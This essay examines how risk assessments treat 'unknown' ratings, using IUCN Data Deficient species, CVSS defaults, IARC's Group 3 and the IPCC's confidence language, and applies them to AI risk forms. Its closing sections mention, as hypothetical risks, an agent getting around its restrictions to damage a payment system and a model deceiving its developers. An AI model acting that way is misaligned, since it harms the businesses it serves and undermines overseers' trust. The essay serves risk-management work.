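Conservationists have used an "unknown" label on a large scale. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts surviving wild species into five ordered categories: Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Another category, Data Deficient, is outside this order. In its guidelines, IUCN (2025) tells assessors to use it when all five categories are equally plausible. An assessor who knows nothing about a fish therefore can't call it Vulnerable just because that is the middle category.

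Assessors can still reduce a narrower range of plausible categories to a middle one. If Least Concern, Vulnerable and Endangered are equally plausible, the assessor may choose Near Threatened or Vulnerable. The assessor can record the full range in the supporting documents, but the Red List shows a single category.

Few records alone don't make a species Data Deficient. IUCN gives the example of a bird described from two specimens collected in 1851, with a handful of reported sightings since. Bird watchers visit the places where it may survive, and they would probably have noticed a large population. Assessors can therefore infer that fewer than 50 adults remain and list the bird as Critically Endangered. Someone assessing AI risk could likewise distinguish a failure that has never appeared in a closely monitored agent from one that nobody has looked for.

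Conservationists report bounds and a central estimate for whole groups of species. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formulas. Of the 8,011 amphibian species assessed, 37 were extinct. The remaining 7,974 included 2,873 threatened species and 909 that were Data Deficient.

- The lower estimate counts no Data Deficient species as threatened: 2,873 / 7,974 = 36%.
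- The central estimate leaves them out: 2,873 / 7,065 = 41%.
- The upper estimate counts all of them as threatened: (2,873 + 909) / 7,974 = 47%.

Figures in *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* (Sayer, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) illustrate how the gap between the bounds grows with the share of unknowns.

| Group | Data Deficient | Lower | Central | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
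| Mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians | 10% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Freshwater fishes | 18% | 21% | 26% | 40% |
| Dragonflies and damselflies | 29% | 11% | 16% | 41% |
| Freshwater crabs, crayfish and shrimps | 39% | 18% | 30% | 58% |

The bounds allow for dragonflies being less safe than freshwater fishes, even though the central column alone makes them look much safer. In other cases the unknowns make little difference. *A global assessment of the drivers of threatened terrestrial species richness* repeats its analysis with 0%, 50% and 100% of the Data Deficient species counted as threatened, and the results barely change. This check takes little work and can make it unnecessary to argue about which default is right.

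### Are the unknown species like the others?

The central estimate is right only if Data Deficient species are threatened about as often as other species. They may be threatened more often, because a species confined to a small, remote area, such as a frog found in only one valley, is both harder to study and easier to wipe out. According to a researcher quoted by Undark (2016), the species that scientists know well tend to be large, wide-ranging and close to cities.

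In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on 28,363 species with known categories, using data such as where each species lives and what pressures it faces there. They then applied the model to 7,699 Data Deficient species. It classed 56% as threatened, compared with 28% of the species that had enough data.

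They could check some of these predictions, because a later update of the Red List gave categories to 123 of the species. The model had classed 94 of them correctly, or 76%. Its errors in the two directions almost cancelled out, so it had labelled 63 of the 123 as threatened and the update listed 62. That supports using the model to estimate totals, but it would be a poor basis for decisions about a single species. The check is limited, since the species that biologists reassessed may not be typical of the rest.

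Other methods give much lower figures. *How many Data Deficient amphibians are threatened? (2024)* bases its estimate on amphibians that had already left the category. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* uses another automated model for reptiles. *Applying habitat and population‐density models to land‐cover time series* bases its estimate for mammals on changes in habitat.

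| Group | Threatened, among species with enough data | Data Deficient species, Borgelt and colleagues | Data Deficient species, other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 39% | 85% | 50% |
| Reptiles | 19% | 59% | 29% |
| Mammals | 26% | 61% | 22% |

Five of the six predictions are above the figure for well-studied species, so the average is probably too optimistic a default here, though it is unclear by how much. For amphibians as a whole, using the 85% figure instead of the 50% figure would raise the threatened share by only four percentage points, from 42% to 46%.

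A more elaborate default can hide the same assumption. The Red List Index tracks how extinction risk changes over time. According to its technical notes, published by CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, analysts estimate the uncertainty that Data Deficient species add by giving each one a random category, in the proportions found among the other species. They repeat this 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. If we applied this method to the threatened share of amphibians, the interval would run from about 40.3% to 41.0%, much narrower than the bounds of 36% and 47%. It would be that narrow because all 1,000 draws are based on the assumption that unknown species resemble known ones, and that assumption is in doubt.

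### "Not Defined" in software security

Software security has tried both a middle default and a worst-case one. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and the score can reflect how much an organisation needs its data to stay confidential, accurate and available. The organisation rates each need Low, Medium or High, or enters "Not Defined" if it has too little information to choose.

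In version 3.1, FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, gave Not Defined "the same effect on the overall Environmental Score" as Medium. The weights are 0.5 for Low, 1 for Medium and 1.5 for High, and Not Defined also gets 1. Suppose a flaw lets anyone with an ordinary account on a company's AI agent read all its data remotely, but not change or delete anything. The formula gives these scores:

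| The company's need for confidentiality | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.7 | Medium |
| Medium | 6.5 | Medium |
| Not Defined | 6.5 | Medium |
| High | 8.3 | High |

A company that has never considered how sensitive its data are gets the same score of 6.5 as one that has studied the question and settled on Medium. Only the full CVSS record shows the difference, with an X for the first company and an M for the second.

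Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification changed the rule so that Not Defined has "the same effect as assigning High as the worst case". The stated reason is that a missing value should be treated as a "reasonable worst case". Under version 3.1, a company that suspected its need was High could keep the lower score by leaving the field empty. Under version 4.0, filling in the field can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so a company that wants a lower score has to find out what its need is.

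The older version treated ignorance inconsistently. When analysts didn't say whether attack code existed or whether a fix was available, it already used the worst case. In the field for how credible the reports of a flaw were, a blank had no effect, but "Unknown" multiplied the score by 0.92, which could reduce a 7.5 to a 6.9 and move the flaw from High to Medium. Recording doubt therefore produced a lower score than skipping the question. A lower score makes sense if the analyst doubts that the flaw exists, but not if she is unsure how much damage it could do.

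Even version 4.0 doesn't assume the worst for every missing value. Suppliers can state whether a flaw might injure people, but this is optional and has no effect on the score. FIRST warns that a missing value does not mean there is no safety risk. A hospital that sorts flaws by score alone could easily miss this warning.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assumes the worst about flaws published without details. Its staff score such a flaw 10.0, the worst possible score, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. The page explains that details are typically missing because a vendor has declined to give them. The rule therefore gives a vendor with a minor flaw a good reason to describe it.

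Worst-case scores for flaws without details create a problem for the people who have to fix them. Suppose a company has 100 flaws to deal with, 30 of them without details, and can fix 20 a week. If it works down the list by score, it will spend the first week and half of the second on flaws it knows nothing about, while a well-documented 9.8 waits. A worst-case default therefore works much better as a starting point than as a permanent rating. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* tries to reduce the problem by limiting the worst case to plausible scenarios, as the UK register does, and by having users refine the vendor's score with their own information.

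### Why "not classifiable" sounds safe

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances and activities by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is carcinogenic, Group 2A is probably carcinogenic, and Group 2B is possibly carcinogenic. Group 3 is "not classifiable", and IARC warns that this is not a finding of safety and often means there are large gaps in the research.

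Despite the warning, a reader who goes from 1 to 2A to 2B will naturally take 3 as the next step down. In 2019 IARC abolished Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", which held a single chemical, so "unknown" is now at the bottom of the list, where people expect to find "safe". Talc shows how misleading this can be. IARC had put inhaled talc without asbestos in Group 3, and in 2024 it moved talc to Group 2A.

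Group 3 also mixes two kinds of ignorance. IARC put coffee there in 2016 after its experts had reviewed more than 1,000 studies, while other substances in the group have hardly been studied. A funder would want to know the difference, because another small study would add little to what we know about coffee but might add a lot about an obscure dye. An AI risk form could use two labels, "not examined" and "examined, but unresolved". Both should be kept separate from the numerical scores, as Data Deficient is kept separate on the Red List.

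### Rating the evidence separately

An "unknown" box suits an assessor with almost no evidence. Most assessors have some, and a separate mark for its quality lets them give a rating while showing that the evidence for it is weak. The risk researcher Terje Aven and his colleagues call this quality the strength of knowledge. They count knowledge as weak if the assessment relies on strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. They count it as strong only if none of these applies. On a risk matrix, the mark could be a letter or a shade next to each risk. The help desk with 200 comparable cases would get "3, strong", and the supplier's untested chatbot would get "3, weak".

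Aven also suggests how the mark should affect decisions. If a calculated risk is far below the acceptable limit, it passes unless the knowledge behind it is weak. If it is slightly below the limit, it passes only if the knowledge is strong. The mark can therefore change a decision, which a footnote about data quality wouldn't do. But the scale also has a middle level, so someone who doesn't know how good the evidence is can write "moderate", and ignorance is again recorded as a middle value. Asking about data, agreement and understanding separately makes that harder to do.

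The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long used a two-part system. Its authors state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can quantify the uncertainty, they add a likelihood term, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The middle term, "about as likely as not", covers 33% to 66%. In 2005 the IPCC told its authors not to use the middle of the scale to express a lack of knowledge. An AI risk form could print the same instruction beside the middle score of 3.

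The IPCC can also report a possible extreme without assigning it a probability. In 2021 it put the likely rise in sea level by 2100, under very high emissions, at 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. A town planning a beach car park can use the likely range, but the owners of a coastal nuclear plant will want to consider a rise of 2 metres.

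Readers don't always understand such terms as the writers intend. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities IPCC sentences conveyed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, so people took "very likely" to mean less likely than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. Their answers matched the definitions more closely when the sentences gave the numbers beside the words.

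Ratings of evidence quality also have some effect on readers. In 2021, researchers at the Winton Centre reported two experiments in which 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People who read that the evidence was low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective. People who read that it was high quality responded much like those who read nothing about quality. Readers seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, and so to take a 3 with no note on its evidence as a measurement. The differences were small, though, and the participants were members of the public, so the experiments can't establish how a safety committee would react.

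### Letting people say "don't know"

People will give opinions about things that don't exist if a form seems to expect it. In the late 1970s, researchers asked people around Cincinnati about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975". About a third offered an opinion on it. The share fell sharply when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion. An explicit "unknown" option should therefore remove many worthless ratings from assessors who have never heard of a risk.

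A "no opinion" option may remove some good answers as well as guesses. In 2002 the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments from three household surveys in which only some people were offered the option. If it had removed only guesses, the remaining answers should have been more reliable, but they weren't. The option was most popular among people with less education, among people answering privately instead of aloud, and on questions late in the survey. This suggests that many people chose it to save effort.

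Experts rating AI risks may be less inclined to choose "unknown" just to save effort. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey chose "I don't know" much more often for an unfamiliar management term than they did overall. If they had just been tired, they would probably have spread those answers more evenly. But a tired engineer with 30 risks to rate might well tick "unknown" for the last ten. A follow-up question such as "What would you need to see to give a rating?" would help, because answering it takes about as much thought as rating the risk. The organisation would also learn from the answers what to do next.

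### What happens to a risk after the label

Once a risk is marked "unknown", people may stop thinking about it. Borgelt and colleagues write that biodiversity studies generally ignore Data Deficient species and sometimes treat them as not threatened. *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* argues that leaving them out undermines reporting on global targets, although adding predictions for them made little difference in the two seas it covers. A company dashboard that averages a column will usually skip cells that contain a word. The runaway agent would then influence the average more if someone carelessly rated it 3 than if they honestly marked it "unknown".

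The label can also be a reason to act. *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* uses it to identify where biologists should look next. Between the global amphibian assessments of 2004 and 2022, the Data Deficient share fell from 22.5% to 11.3% as new information came in, according to Luedtke and colleagues. That progress took 18 years, which is long enough for a species to die out, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in a single year.

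Some people will choose "unknown" because it suits them. If a 5 would block a launch and an "unknown" would not, a manager who fears a 5 has a reason to cancel the test. Counting unknowns as the worst case removes that reason, much as giving zero marks for silence does in company scorecards. But if "unknown" blocks the launch and a 3 doesn't, an assessor with no idea is better off writing 3, which the "unknown" category was supposed to prevent. A scheme that counts unknowns as the worst case must therefore also require evidence for every score. The "cannot rule out" rule relies on the same burden of proof.

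A company can keep an unknown from being forgotten by giving it an owner, a test and a deadline. For the refund agent, the entry might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Agent gets around its restrictions and damages the payment system |
| Rating | Unknown, not examined |
| Owner | Head of payment security |
| Test | Two outside specialists spend a week attacking a copy of the system |
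| Deadline | 1 March |
| Until then | Treat as 5: a person approves every refund over $200 |
| If the deadline passes | The agent loses access to the payment system |

The last two lines matter most because without an interim rule, the company runs the full risk while it waits, and without a consequence, the owner can keep moving the date. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for explaining security alarms comes with such a consequence. Luedtke and colleagues note that Red List assessments count as out of date after ten years, which is a much milder consequence.

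Testing everything at once may cost too much. The researcher in the Undark article found that for Data Deficient species, combining predictive models with limited fieldwork was always more cost-effective than spending the whole budget on field surveys. A company with 40 unknowns could spend an hour on each, asking what the system can reach and what it could break, then run week-long tests only on the five or six that look worst.

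A deadline for replacing an "unknown" rating can do harm when no test exists for the risk. Two specialists can find out in a week whether they can break into a payment system, but they have no way to test whether a future model will deceive its developers. A risk owner who has to rate that possibility by a fixed date may simply make up a number. For such a risk, the rating should stay "unknown", and the deadline should trigger a review of the interim safeguards.
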